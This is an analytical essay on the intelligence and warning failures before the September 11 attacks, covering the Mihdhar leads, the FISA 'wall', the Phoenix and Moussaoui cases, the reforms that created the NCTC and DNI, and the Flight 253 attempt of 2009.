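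The FAA could issue airlines binding security directives or nonbinding information circulars. It issued few directives that summer, and none tightened security at checkpoints or on board. Its circulars mostly urged airlines to be alert. The FAA also raised the possibility of suicide hijackings in a CD-ROM it gave airlines and airports, but added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction."

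A directive to follow existing procedures more carefully might not have helped much. The airlines' checkpoint guide allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches long. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while the State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. Flight crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, because hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate. A pilots' representative said early in 2001 that he would open even a vault-like cockpit door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. Warning crews that the next hijackers might want to die would have cost little, but somebody first had to take that possibility seriously enough to rewrite the training.

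### The briefing of 6 August

President George W. Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US," which he received on 6 August. It was the 36th briefing item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about an attack in the United States. Two of the analysts who worked on it saw it as a chance to convey that the danger was current and serious.

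Most of the article covered 1997 to 1999. Near the end it mentioned signs that someone in the United States might be preparing a hijacking or another kind of attack, and noted that people had recently been watching federal buildings in New York. It closed by reporting that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden, and that the CIA and FBI were looking into a May call to a US embassy about a group planning attacks with explosives.

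Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had read the article as history. He already knew that al Qaeda was dangerous, and he found it heartening that 70 investigations were under way. He added that his administration would have acted against any cell inside the country if his advisers had reported one. Grabo's axiom was that a leader must know he has been warned, and it isn't clear that Bush knew. The article answered his own question and made no recommendations, and the figure of 70 suggested that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The Commission observed that the CIA had only repeated what the FBI told it, and that nobody checked what the number was based on.

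The next day a version with the same title went to a wider group of officials. It left out the reference to hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations. Ashcroft, Pickard and Clarke, the officials responsible for acting at home, received this less detailed version. Clarke's committee did not meet to discuss it. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed a possible al Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September.

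### A foreign threat to domestic targets

The 9/11 Commission gave two causes for the difference between the response abroad and at home. One was the foreign-domestic divide between the agencies that watched for threats overseas and those responsible for security in the United States. The CIA and its partners were looking for attacks on American interests abroad, while the domestic agencies were waiting for signs of sleeper cells, groups of terrorists already living in the country. The hijackers came from abroad to attack targets in America, and "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets."

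The divide also affected how officials read vague reports. When the location of a possible attack was unspecified, they presumed it would be overseas again, though they didn't rule out the United States. The presumption was reasonable, since al Qaeda's recent successes had been in Kenya, Tanzania and Yemen. But as a result, the most ambiguous reports led to precautions only abroad, when they could have justified some at home as well.

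The other cause was that the domestic agencies did not know what to do. Roger Cressey of the NSC staff said that the agencies working overseas needed no instructions because they had experience with such threats and a "playbook." The domestic agencies had no response plan setting out in advance who would do what after an alarm, and nobody told them to write one. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, said that he and Rice did not think coordinating the domestic agencies was their job. They regarded Clarke's committee as the bridge between foreign and domestic threats, but according to Cressey, the committee did not tell the agencies how to respond.

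Four days after the attacks, however, Clarke wrote to Rice that the domestic agencies, including the FAA, had known that his committee expected a major attack and that it could come in the United States. He may well have been right about what they knew, but they could have known all of it and still had no idea what to do about it.

The missing plan seems the more damaging of the two causes. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, was on the domestic side of the divide. He felt sure that something was going to happen and expected an attack on 4 July, but he found the information "nebulous" and later wished that he had had 500 analysts working on it instead of two. An agency without planned protective steps can avert almost none of the loss, so its e in the threshold formula is close to zero, and no probability of attack, however high, seems to justify acting. In this sense the agencies'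 passivity that summer was almost rational, and their mistake was not having made a plan before then.

The government had also never settled how large L, the possible loss, might be. On 4 September Clarke sent Rice a note asking "Is al Qida a big deal?" He wrote that one view held the network to be a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, in which case existing policy might be about right. Clarke thought the danger was far greater, but even he asked Rice to imagine an attack that killed hundreds of people, not thousands. The intelligence agencies could have brought the disagreement into the open with a National Intelligence Estimate, but they completed none on terrorism after 1997.

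### Khalid al Mihdhar

The specific leads were a separate problem because they named people who were in the United States or on their way there. The longest series of leads concerned Khalid al Mihdhar, a Saudi who helped hijack the airliner that struck the Pentagon. *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, traces the case to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

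In late 1999 the NSA analysed messages about three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and learned of a planned meeting in Malaysia. Intelligence officials suspected that Khalid and Nawaf were part of "an operational cadre." The NSA did not try to find out who they were, because it saw its role as supporting other agencies and waited for them to ask. If an agency had asked, the NSA would quickly have identified Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi from its own database. State Department records would then have shown that he had a US visa, issued in the same city and at almost the same time as Khalid's.

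The operation began well. American officials and their foreign partners identified Khalid as Mihdhar, copied his passport, which contained the visa, and tracked him to Kuala Lumpur on 5 January 2000. A CIA cable stated that the FBI had received his travel documents, but the staff thought the evidence contradicted this. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a later review by the Justice Department's inspector general, mentions that the CIA drafted a report to the FBI about the visa but never sent it. The FBI's leaders did hear about the operation, and that the CIA was leading it and would tell them if any part of the case concerned the FBI.

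On 8 January Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with Hazmi and a third man. The request to watch for them arrived too late, and they disappeared into the city. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the suspects, though the staff found no evidence that anyone was. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. They moved to San Diego, where they lived with a longtime FBI informant.

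In March the Bangkok office reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the al Qaeda unit opened the cable and did nothing. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work.

The staff expected readers to object that hindsight had picked this lead out of hundreds. They replied that al Qaeda was the government's top security concern in January 2000, and that analysts already considered the sources of these intercepts among their best. This is a good answer for the first two weeks, but it is less convincing for March, when the millennium alert was over and the cable was one more item about a man whose name its readers did not recognize.

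In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors, and investigators learned that a man known as Khallad had helped direct the attack. In January 2001, a year after the Kuala Lumpur meeting, a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI identified Khallad in a photograph from the meeting, which tied Mihdhar to a senior terrorist. The CIA did not resume its search for Mihdhar, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the agency did not tell the FBI's *Cole* investigators about the identification. An FBI agent was present when the source spoke, but he didn't understand the source's languages, and the CIA officer with him usually did not translate.

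### What three groups knew on 11 June

In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John," wondered where the expected attacks might occur. He reviewed old cables about Kuala Lumpur, saw that Mihdhar had a US visa, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up." Because he was thinking about Malaysia, he did not ask whether Mihdhar was in the United States. He later compared the CIA to a team playing zone defence, in which each player guards an area, and the FBI to one playing man-to-man. When Mihdhar left Southeast Asia, nobody who had been watching that area kept tracking him.

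John's interest led indirectly to a meeting in New York on 11 June. An FBI analyst, "Jane," and a CIA analyst, "Dave," went to see the agents working on the *Cole* case and brought three photographs from Kuala Lumpur. By the Commission's account, the people in the room had most of what they needed to start looking for Mihdhar:

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Dave (CIA) | Mihdhar had a US visa and had planned to visit New York; Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles; a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad |
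| Jane (FBI headquarters) | Mihdhar's name; NSA reports that linked him to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East |
| New York agents (FBI) | The same facility, from their work on the 1998 embassy bombings; Khallad's part in the *Cole* attack |

The agents asked who the men in the photographs were and why somebody had been following them. Dave volunteered nothing, and he later told investigators he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew the answers. She withheld the NSA reports because they carried a notice against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

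Participants gave the Justice Department's inspector general conflicting accounts of the meeting. One New York agent described an argument in which Jane refused to say more, while Jane, Dave and another analyst remembered the photographs as a minor item at the end. The inspector general could not settle what had happened and left open exactly what Dave had known, but did find that no supervisor had helped prepare the meeting and that there was no record of an agenda. The agent who felt shut out did not take the matter to a supervisor. Jane withheld NSA reports that had gone to the FBI's New York office when they first came out, about 18 months earlier.

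### The wall

Jane was following what officials called "the wall," the barriers between intelligence work and criminal investigation. It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law that lets a special court approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents in the United States. Courts read the law to require that the "primary purpose" of a search be foreign intelligence, which kept the FBI from using FISA to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. The Justice Department concluded that FISA investigators could brief prosecutors on what they found, but that prosecutors could not direct or control the collection.

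The Justice Department became more cautious after it prosecuted the spy Aldrich Ames in 1994. FBI agents and prosecutors had consulted each other so often in that case that department lawyers feared a judge would decide the agents and prosecutors had misused the FISA warrants. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that still required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how it did so.

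The 9/11 Commission describes how the wall soon went well beyond Reno's 1995 procedures in practice. The office that took FISA applications to the court made itself the only channel to criminal prosecutors, though the procedures did not give it that role, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it lost that control. The procedures covered sharing between agents and prosecutors, but FBI leaders and others extended them to sharing between intelligence agents and criminal agents, some of whom were on the same squad. A deputy director of the FBI warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe that they could not share any FISA material with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence at all, including CIA and NSA reports that had nothing to do with FISA. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that people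 were routinely ignoring the intent of the procedures.

Each step protected somebody from a specific risk, such as a failed prosecution or an angry judge. Withholding too much information had no consequences for anyone until there was an attack, so agents who were unsure of the rules had good reason not to share it.

### A routine search

That summer John asked "Mary," an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's al Qaeda unit, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She began on 24 July. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and saw at once what it meant. The next day the INS told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July, and that it had no record of Hazmi leaving. By 24 August both men were on the State Department's watchlist.

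Jane took on the search inside the United States. She called an agent in New York to say that a request was coming, but she did not send it until 28 August. In her email she asked him to start as soon as possible, but she marked the formal request "Routine," which gave the New York office 30 days to respond.

A supervisor in New York passed the request to an agent on the intelligence side. One of the *Cole* investigators read it and wanted to help, but Jane told him he could not take part because he was on the criminal side, and that he had to destroy his copy. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die." The 9/11 Commission later found that Jane had misunderstood the rules. The *Cole* agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the criminal case he was already working on, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with him. DOJ OIG found that Jane did not ask the NSA for permission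 until 27 August, 11 weeks after the New York meeting.

The misunderstanding kept the agents who knew most about al Qaeda out of the search and left it to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He began a few days later and checked local records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request to the FBI's Los Angeles office.

The agent did what the request asked, well within his 30 days. But the people who had set its priority did not connect the search with the warnings that had worried Clarke and Tenet all summer. An official who had seen both the request and the summer's reports could hardly have called the search routine. There is no evidence that anyone above a deputy section chief at FBI headquarters discussed it substantively.

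It is uncertain whether a faster search would have worked. Mihdhar and Hazmi were using their real names, and the 9/11 Commission believed the FBI might have found them with more people and a very different approach. Even a search started on 23 August would have needed luck as well as skill. Some FBI witnesses said that agents who found the men could only have followed them onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, because the FBI could have held both for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and their detention alone could have derailed the plot.

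### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and the New York office that an unusual number of people of interest to investigators were attending aviation schools in Arizona. He suspected that bin Laden might be coordinating this. He proposed that the FBI list such schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek authority to obtain visa information on applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11, and the New York office took no action. The FBI acknowledges in DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* that it should have analysed the memo and sent it to its field offices and other agencies.

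The Phoenix memo's author worried mainly about someone planting a bomb on an aircraft, and the memo did not predict the attacks. The 9/11 Commission did not think prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take the Zacarias Moussaoui case more seriously a month later.

Moussaoui, a French citizen, had almost no flying experience but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August. An agent there suspected that he was an extremist who might hijack an aircraft, and the INS arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but they and headquarters doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. A FISA warrant required them to show that he was an agent of a foreign power. French intelligence connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but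 headquarters decided that this was not enough.

When a Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he wanted to prevent someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, the agent he was speaking to dismissed the possibility. On 13 September, two days after the attacks, British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan, information that would probably have secured the warrant in August.

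The Minneapolis agents took responsibility for the case and pursued it urgently, but they couldn't approve the search or bring the case to the officials who were worrying about al Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission found that Pickard did not learn of the arrest until 11 September. Tenet heard about it on 23 August, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." He had been telling colleagues all summer that an attack was coming, so he was better placed than almost anyone to see a connection, but he said that no link to al Qaeda was apparent to him at the time. He regarded it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

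The agents in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York were doing their jobs. But the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI had no effective analytical program, so it had nobody to read the three files together.

### Specialists without an attending physician

The 9/11 Commission staff thought it was literally true but "profoundly misleading" to say that the CIA forgot to put Mihdhar on a watchlist. Turning him and Hazmi back at the border might not have stopped the plot, because neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. The watchlist would not have kept them off a domestic flight either, because the FAA did not use it for that.

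Following them might have achieved more. In December 2000 Hani Hanjour, one of the plot's pilots, joined Hazmi, and the two later met other hijackers in northern Virginia. A patient FBI team could conceivably have found several members of the plot this way. It could also have lost track of them. The intelligence agencies never had the chance to weigh that risk, and the staff admitted that the agencies might have judged it too high.

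The staff identified two mistakes in how the CIA managed the case. Nobody gathered what all the agencies knew about the men or set up ways to spot them along their likely routes, although a traveller with a US visa might be expected to go to the United States. When the staff asked who should have done these things, James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, said that everyone involved was responsible, above all the officers in the field. He also said that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage all the work involved. The head of the center's al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did, and he was unsure whether he could order the NSA to search its own database. The staff observed that responsibility tended to spread so widely that in effect no one held it.

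In December 1998 Tenet wrote to several senior officials that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The memorandum had little effect on any of the agencies. The director of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it was meant for the other agencies.

The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each run their own tests and write their own prescriptions, with no attending physician in charge of the patient's overall treatment. Seven of the ten missed opportunities it lists between January 2000 and August 2001 concern Mihdhar and Hazmi. In most of those seven, one agency failed to share information with another, as the comparison would suggest.

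An attending physician does not need to know more than the specialists, but must have the authority to ask each of them for results and must notice when nobody has ordered a test. Someone in that role could have handled Mihdhar's case without special insight, because it concerned one man and a few obvious questions. The comparison works less well for the leads taken together, because doctors know that they are all treating the same patient. In August 2001 nobody knew that the Phoenix memo, the arrest in Minneapolis and the search in New York were related, and there could be no single case to manage until someone suspected that they were.

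A case could be assigned to the wrong kind of unit, as happened with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. The United States had already indicted him for an earlier plot, so the CIA gave his case to a branch that hunted fugitives. That branch was supposed to catch him, and no unit had the job of working out what he was doing. In June 2001 a source reported that he was sending people to the United States to carry out attacks for bin Laden. In late August another report gave his nickname as Mukhtar, a name that analysts had seen that spring in connection with terrorist planning.

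### A method not really tried

Intelligence officers had spent decades since Pearl Harbor working out how to detect a surprise attack, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission found that almost all versions of their method had four steps in common, and it described what happened to each before September 11:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. The Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believed that a study from the enemy's point of view would soon have identified the main difficulty, which was to find a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet.
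2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities. The Center listed none for this kind of attack. One might have been a terrorist suspect taking lessons on large jets.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible. Nobody asked for any, so the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest had no effect on warning.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange an earlier alarm. Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts examined how to protect an aircraft from such an attack, or how to stop one that terrorists had already seized.

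The Commission therefore wrote that the methods did not fail but "were not really tried." It made an exception for al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which analysts had studied properly.

Several officials had imagined an attack of this kind before September 11. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said that they could send up fighters but would need orders from the president, and had no mechanism for getting them. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario. In August 1999 FAA analysts described a "suicide hijacking operation" but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of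 prisoners. None of these people was responsible for turning the idea into a list of warning signs, and no one developed it further.

Hindsight is also a problem, as the Commission acknowledged by quoting Wohlstetter. Flight lessons are easy to choose as the telltale sign once one knows how the attack happened. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. Flight lessons were also a weak sign by themselves, since the FAA had remarked that it was not unusual for people from the Middle East to train at American flight schools. In terms of the odds formula, flagging such students would have produced mostly false alarms.

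Analysts could have watched for warning signs without picking the right attack from the start. They could have listed a dozen dangerous possibilities, with two or three signs for each, and still had few enough to check. Moussaoui would have stood out from other flight students because he had none of the usual qualifications for a 747 simulator and became agitated when agents asked about his travels near Afghanistan. A list would not have proved that he was planning anything, but it would have given someone at headquarters a reason to ask whether any other field office had seen something similar, and the Phoenix office had written its memo a month earlier.

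By 2001 responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks had passed from the national intelligence officer for warning to the Counterterrorist Center. The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, but most of their work concerned collecting intelligence. Tenet recognized in late 2000 that the Center's strategic analysis of al Qaeda was too weak. In July 2001 the Center created a branch for strategic analysis, but had trouble finding the ten or so analysts it wanted. The branch's chief reported for duty on 10 September.

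## Whether reorganizing government closes the gap

The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to specialists with no attending physician, and in the last chapter of its report it proposed that the government appoint someone to fill that role. It thought the usual complaints about watchlists, information sharing and unconnected dots described "the symptoms, not the disease." The underlying problem, in its view, was that nobody managed a case from start to finish. No official could draw on every agency's intelligence, assign tasks across agencies, track progress and quickly take obstacles to someone able to remove them.

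### The Commission's remedy

The Commission wanted the agencies to move from cooperation to joint action. When agencies cooperate, one defines the problem and asks the others for help. The CIA worked this way in January 2000, when it ran the surveillance in Kuala Lumpur and said it would tell the FBI if any part of the case concerned the bureau. When agencies act jointly, people from several of them study the case together and plan from the start how to manage it. The Commission's model was the military, where the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had put units from different services under joint commanders in the field and required officers to serve outside their own service to win promotion.

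For terrorism, the joint command would be a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). The government had opened a Terrorist Threat Integration Center in 2003, but under its rules it could analyse threats but had no operational authority. The NCTC would also plan operations, assign each task to an agency and check that the agencies had completed their tasks. The agencies would still carry out the operations.

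The Commission's worked example is plainly modelled on the Mihdhar case. The NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center works out who he is and where he might go next. It then assigns tasks to the CIA overseas, the Department of Homeland Security at the borders and the FBI inside the country, and it revises the plan as the case develops. An agency head who objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president.

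The Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director to fix a different failure, the weak management of the intelligence agencies as a group. The Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, managing the other agencies and advising the president. No recent director had done all three well, and management usually suffered. The director was responsible for the performance of all the agencies but did not control most of their money, could not hire or fire most of their leaders and could not set common standards for their staff and computers. This helps explain why Tenet's 1998 memorandum declaring war on al Qaeda had so little effect. The new director would not run the CIA and would have the powers that Tenet lacked.

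The Commission also proposed changing the rules on secrecy. Agencies released information only to people with a proven "need to know," which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need it. The Commission wanted agencies to write each report first in a form that many people could read, keep the details of its source separate, and let analysts from other agencies search their databases.

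The Commission recognized that the center it proposed might concentrate too much power in one place. It also quoted Schelling's foreword on Pearl Harbor, which describes "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost." It hoped that no commission writing about a later attack would find the quotation so apt.

### What Congress enacted and withheld

President Bush created the NCTC by executive order in August 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center*. That December, Congress established the center in law through the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which also created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Congress followed the Commission's design for the center fairly closely but gave the DNI much less authority than the Commission had asked for.

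| Power | What the Commission proposed | What the 2004 Act provided |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Director inside the Executive Office of the President | Director outside it |
| Moving money between agencies | Director free to shift funds to meet new priorities | White House budget office must approve; above $150 million or 5% of a department's intelligence funds in a year, so must the department's head |
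| Choosing agency heads | Director approves and submits nominations for all the main agencies | Director recommends the head of the CIA, can block the choice for the NSA and several others, and only gives advice on the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| The center's say over counterterrorism leaders elsewhere | Right to concur in the choice of five, including those at the CIA and FBI | No such right in the section on the center |

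The Act also required the president to implement the director's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the responsibilities of department heads. A secretary of defense who disliked an instruction from the director could cite that clause.

The U.S. Code's section *National Counterterrorism Center* makes the center the government's primary organization for analysing intelligence on terrorism, except for purely domestic terrorism. The center can assign roles to other agencies and monitor their progress, but its director "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations." The Commission had also recommended this limit, so it did not dilute the reform. The omission of the right to concur in appointments is more significant. The Commission had wanted the center to have that right so that it would not join other bodies with "great nominal authority and little real power."

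If an agency rejects a task, the DNI settles the dispute, and the agency's head can appeal to the president. This gives officials a way to escalate a disputed warning, which they lacked in the Mihdhar case. But the procedure applies only after someone has assigned a task, so it does not help with a report that nobody has taken responsibility for.

### Rival diagnoses

The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks the Commission's account starts too late. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argues that the CIA and FBI failed to adapt after the Cold War, although their leaders knew that terrorism was a growing danger and that the agencies needed reform. She traced what happened to 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies and the FBI, drawn from a dozen unclassified studies from the decade before September 2001. By the day of the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 of them and done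 nothing about 268. She also counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the plot, while the Commission counted ten. She attributes the misses more to old weaknesses in the agencies' structure, culture and incentives than to individual mistakes.

Her first count shows convincingly that little changed, but not that the recommended changes would have worked. The arrangements that Israel's reformers wanted after 1973 had already failed to prevent surprise in the United States. The count also gives a trivial recommendation the same weight as a vital one. It would be more informative alongside the rate at which governments carry out the advice of commissions on other subjects, since 35 out of 340 may be closer to normal than it sounds. The second count depends on hindsight, because only someone who knows the plot can recognize all 23 occasions.

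Zegart's theory can be tested against the reform that followed September 11. She blames the lack of earlier reform on resistance inside the agencies, the interests of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of American government. None of these disappeared after the attacks, so they should have weakened the new reform as well. The limits Congress put on the new director are about what she would predict.

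Paul Pillar, who was deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, argued in a 2006 article, "Good Literature and Bad History," that the Commission misrepresented the strategic intelligence on al Qaeda before the attacks. In his account, the agencies had done a good deal of such work, and the Commission played it down in a history that favoured the reorganization it wanted. If he is right, the Commission recommended restructuring the agencies when much of the problem lay with the people who received their intelligence.

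The best evidence against Pillar comes from officials of the time. Tenet thought the center's strategic analysis of al Qaeda was too weak, and a week before the attacks Clarke was still asking Rice whether the government regarded al Qaeda as a big deal. The agencies may have written more than the Commission acknowledged and still not have settled that question. Pillar was also defending work he had helped to manage. Even if he is right about the analysis, the case for joint planning still holds, because it rests on specific leads that nobody managed.

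Richard Posner and Richard Betts worry more about the drawbacks of centralization. Reviewing the Commission's report for the *New York Times* in 2004, Posner argued that a more centralized system would take longer to get analysis to the president, reduce competition among analysts and cut the number of threats that received serious attention. Betts objected, in Dujmovic's summary, that the centers that pool analysts from several agencies weaken competing analysis, create new barriers to the flow of information and become large bureaucracies that are hard to remove. He also doubted that the DNI was much of a change from the old Director of Central Intelligence, who could have had more authority if presidents had been willing to give it.

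One reply to both men is that a government can put one body in charge of following up a threat while letting others interpret it too. The 2004 Act is meant to do this. It requires the DNI to have agencies regularly produce competing analyses and to put someone in charge of having their conclusions challenged, and it lets departments make their own assessments of terrorist threats. But the Commission had complained that the country had too few skilled analysts for so much duplication, so it is hard to have both a strong center and strong rivals to it. When a real threat tested the arrangement, two agencies had overlapping duties to analyse it.

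### Northwest Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on an airliner from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. The device caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), a branch based in Yemen, had organized the plot. The attempt came five years after the 2004 Act and resembled the kind of case the Commission had used to explain its plan, with scattered reports about a foreign suspect on his way to the United States.

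The *White House Review Summary Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack* (2010) found that the government had enough information to have potentially stopped Abdulmutallab. Agencies had collected most of it since mid-October. They knew something of AQAP's plans and had fragments of information about a man working with the group, who they later concluded was probably Abdulmutallab. On 18 November his father told officers at the US embassy in Abuja that his son might have fallen under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Published analyses had also warned that AQAP could threaten the United States itself. The agencies had therefore given strategic warning and held much of the information needed for a tactical one.

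The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and in the NCTC's watchlisting office decided the evidence against him was too thin, so his name went only into a general database of possible terrorists, which did not bar him from flying. The watchlisting office normally processed information others sent and did not look for more.

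He also held a US visa. The State Department missed it at first because someone had misspelled his name, and the committee thought a search by passport number or for similar spellings would probably have found it. The department could have revoked the visa on its own judgment, but in practice it relied on the intelligence agencies' decision about the watchlist, and the watchlisting staff were waiting for evidence that they did not normally seek.

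Other failures were more ordinary. The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack, and its counterterrorism center ran too narrow a search on his name. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the bureau's own systems because someone had set up her computer account incorrectly. The NSA did not propose him for the database because its information only partly identified him.

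The White House concluded that a lack of information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. The Senate committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, said that some CIA material and signals intelligence never reached the proper places. Both can be correct. Two Republican members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, wrote in their additional views that the CIA and the NCTC each had access to all the relevant reporting. Those two agencies had the clearest duty to put the reports together, but analysts elsewhere lacked the same access, and one of them might have noticed the connection.

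### Who was supposed to follow it up

The Act made the NCTC the primary organization for analysing terrorism, and guidance in 2006 gave it the primary role in assessing particular threats. The CIA also had to analyse terrorist threats, mainly to support its operations overseas. The White House described this overlap as intentional, a second layer of protection in case one agency missed something.

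Neither agency treated the case as its own. The White House found that no part of the counterterrorism community "assumed responsibility for the threat reporting" and followed it through, and that the president's security staff had failed to notice this gap beforehand. The NCTC told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that "no one entity within the [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting the dots, or for the failure to do so. The center said it concentrated on high-level assessments and support for senior policymakers. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest.

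The center's reply resembles what Pavitt told the 9/11 Commission's staff about Mihdhar, that everyone involved had been responsible. The reply is also a possible reading of the law, because "primary" does not mean "sole." But the committee found that the center had the responsibility and the capability to make the connection, and had organized and staffed itself badly for the task.

The value of overlap depends on how each agency behaves when it knows about the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one agency working alone would catch 70% of plots. Two such agencies would together catch 91% if their misses were independent. But if each relied on the other and its own rate fell to 40%, the two would catch only 64%, fewer than the single agency. They would also catch fewer than 91% if they tended to miss the same plots. This was a problem in 2009, when analysts at the CIA, the NCTC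 and the NSA were all concentrating on AQAP attacks in Yemen. In the summer of 2001, officials had similarly read vague threats as threats overseas.

Chambliss and Burr valued the overlap as a check and did not want to abolish it, but they thought one agency still needed to have ultimate responsibility. Their position is a fair answer to Posner and Betts, and the Flight 253 case supports it.

The White House saw no need to reorganize again. It thought the problems of 2009 differed from those of 2001 because the agencies had largely overcome the old barriers to sharing information. Senators Chambliss and Burr, however, called the lack of a responsible agency "essentially the same problem" that the Commission had found. It seems that sharing had improved a great deal, as the White House said, but that responsibility was still unclear.

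### What one case can show

Flight 253 shows that the reform did not guarantee that someone would take responsibility for every serious warning. The law gave the center a mission and its analysts could see the reports, but nobody fully pursued them.

The Abdulmutallab case is not enough to show whether the reform made failures rarer, because some plots would get through even at a much lower failure rate. The White House said that the agencies had often prevented attacks since 2001 and that the public would never hear about many of these successes. Outsiders cannot check this claim or compare the number of prevented attacks with that of earlier years. Officials told the Senate committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab had been among thousands of others and that other threats had looked more pressing. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

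The case also does not show that the Commission's stronger version would have worked. The powers that Congress withheld seem to have mattered little here. The NCTC could have run a few more searches on a man already in its own database without controlling another agency's budget or having a veto over the FBI's appointments. A stronger director might have moved more analysts to AQAP, and the White House did criticize intelligence leaders for not increasing the number. But those leaders could probably have moved more analysts with the powers they had.

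### Information, duty and authority

Reformers often confuse sharing information, assigning a duty and granting authority. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in the dam above a town. If he copies his report to the police, the fire service and the water company, he has shared information. If the mayor tells the fire service to evacuate the houses nearest the dam, the fire service has a duty and will have to answer for it if people are still at home when the dam breaks. If the town also lets the fire service requisition buses and close roads, it has authority. An agency can have any one of these without the others. In 2009 the State Department had authority over the visa but left the judgment to others, while one CIA division had, in the Senate committee's words, "the responsibility, but not the tools."

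Of information, authority and duty, information is the easiest to expand because an agency that shares a report still has it. Authority is harder because a center that gains a say over the FBI's counterterrorism plans takes some control from the FBI. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told the Commission that the armed services had achieved joint command only by giving up turf. He wondered whether the civilian agencies should now do the same, though his own department had more to lose than most. An agency that takes on a duty gives up less power, but inquiries can blame it for failures, so it has reason to describe the duty as shared.

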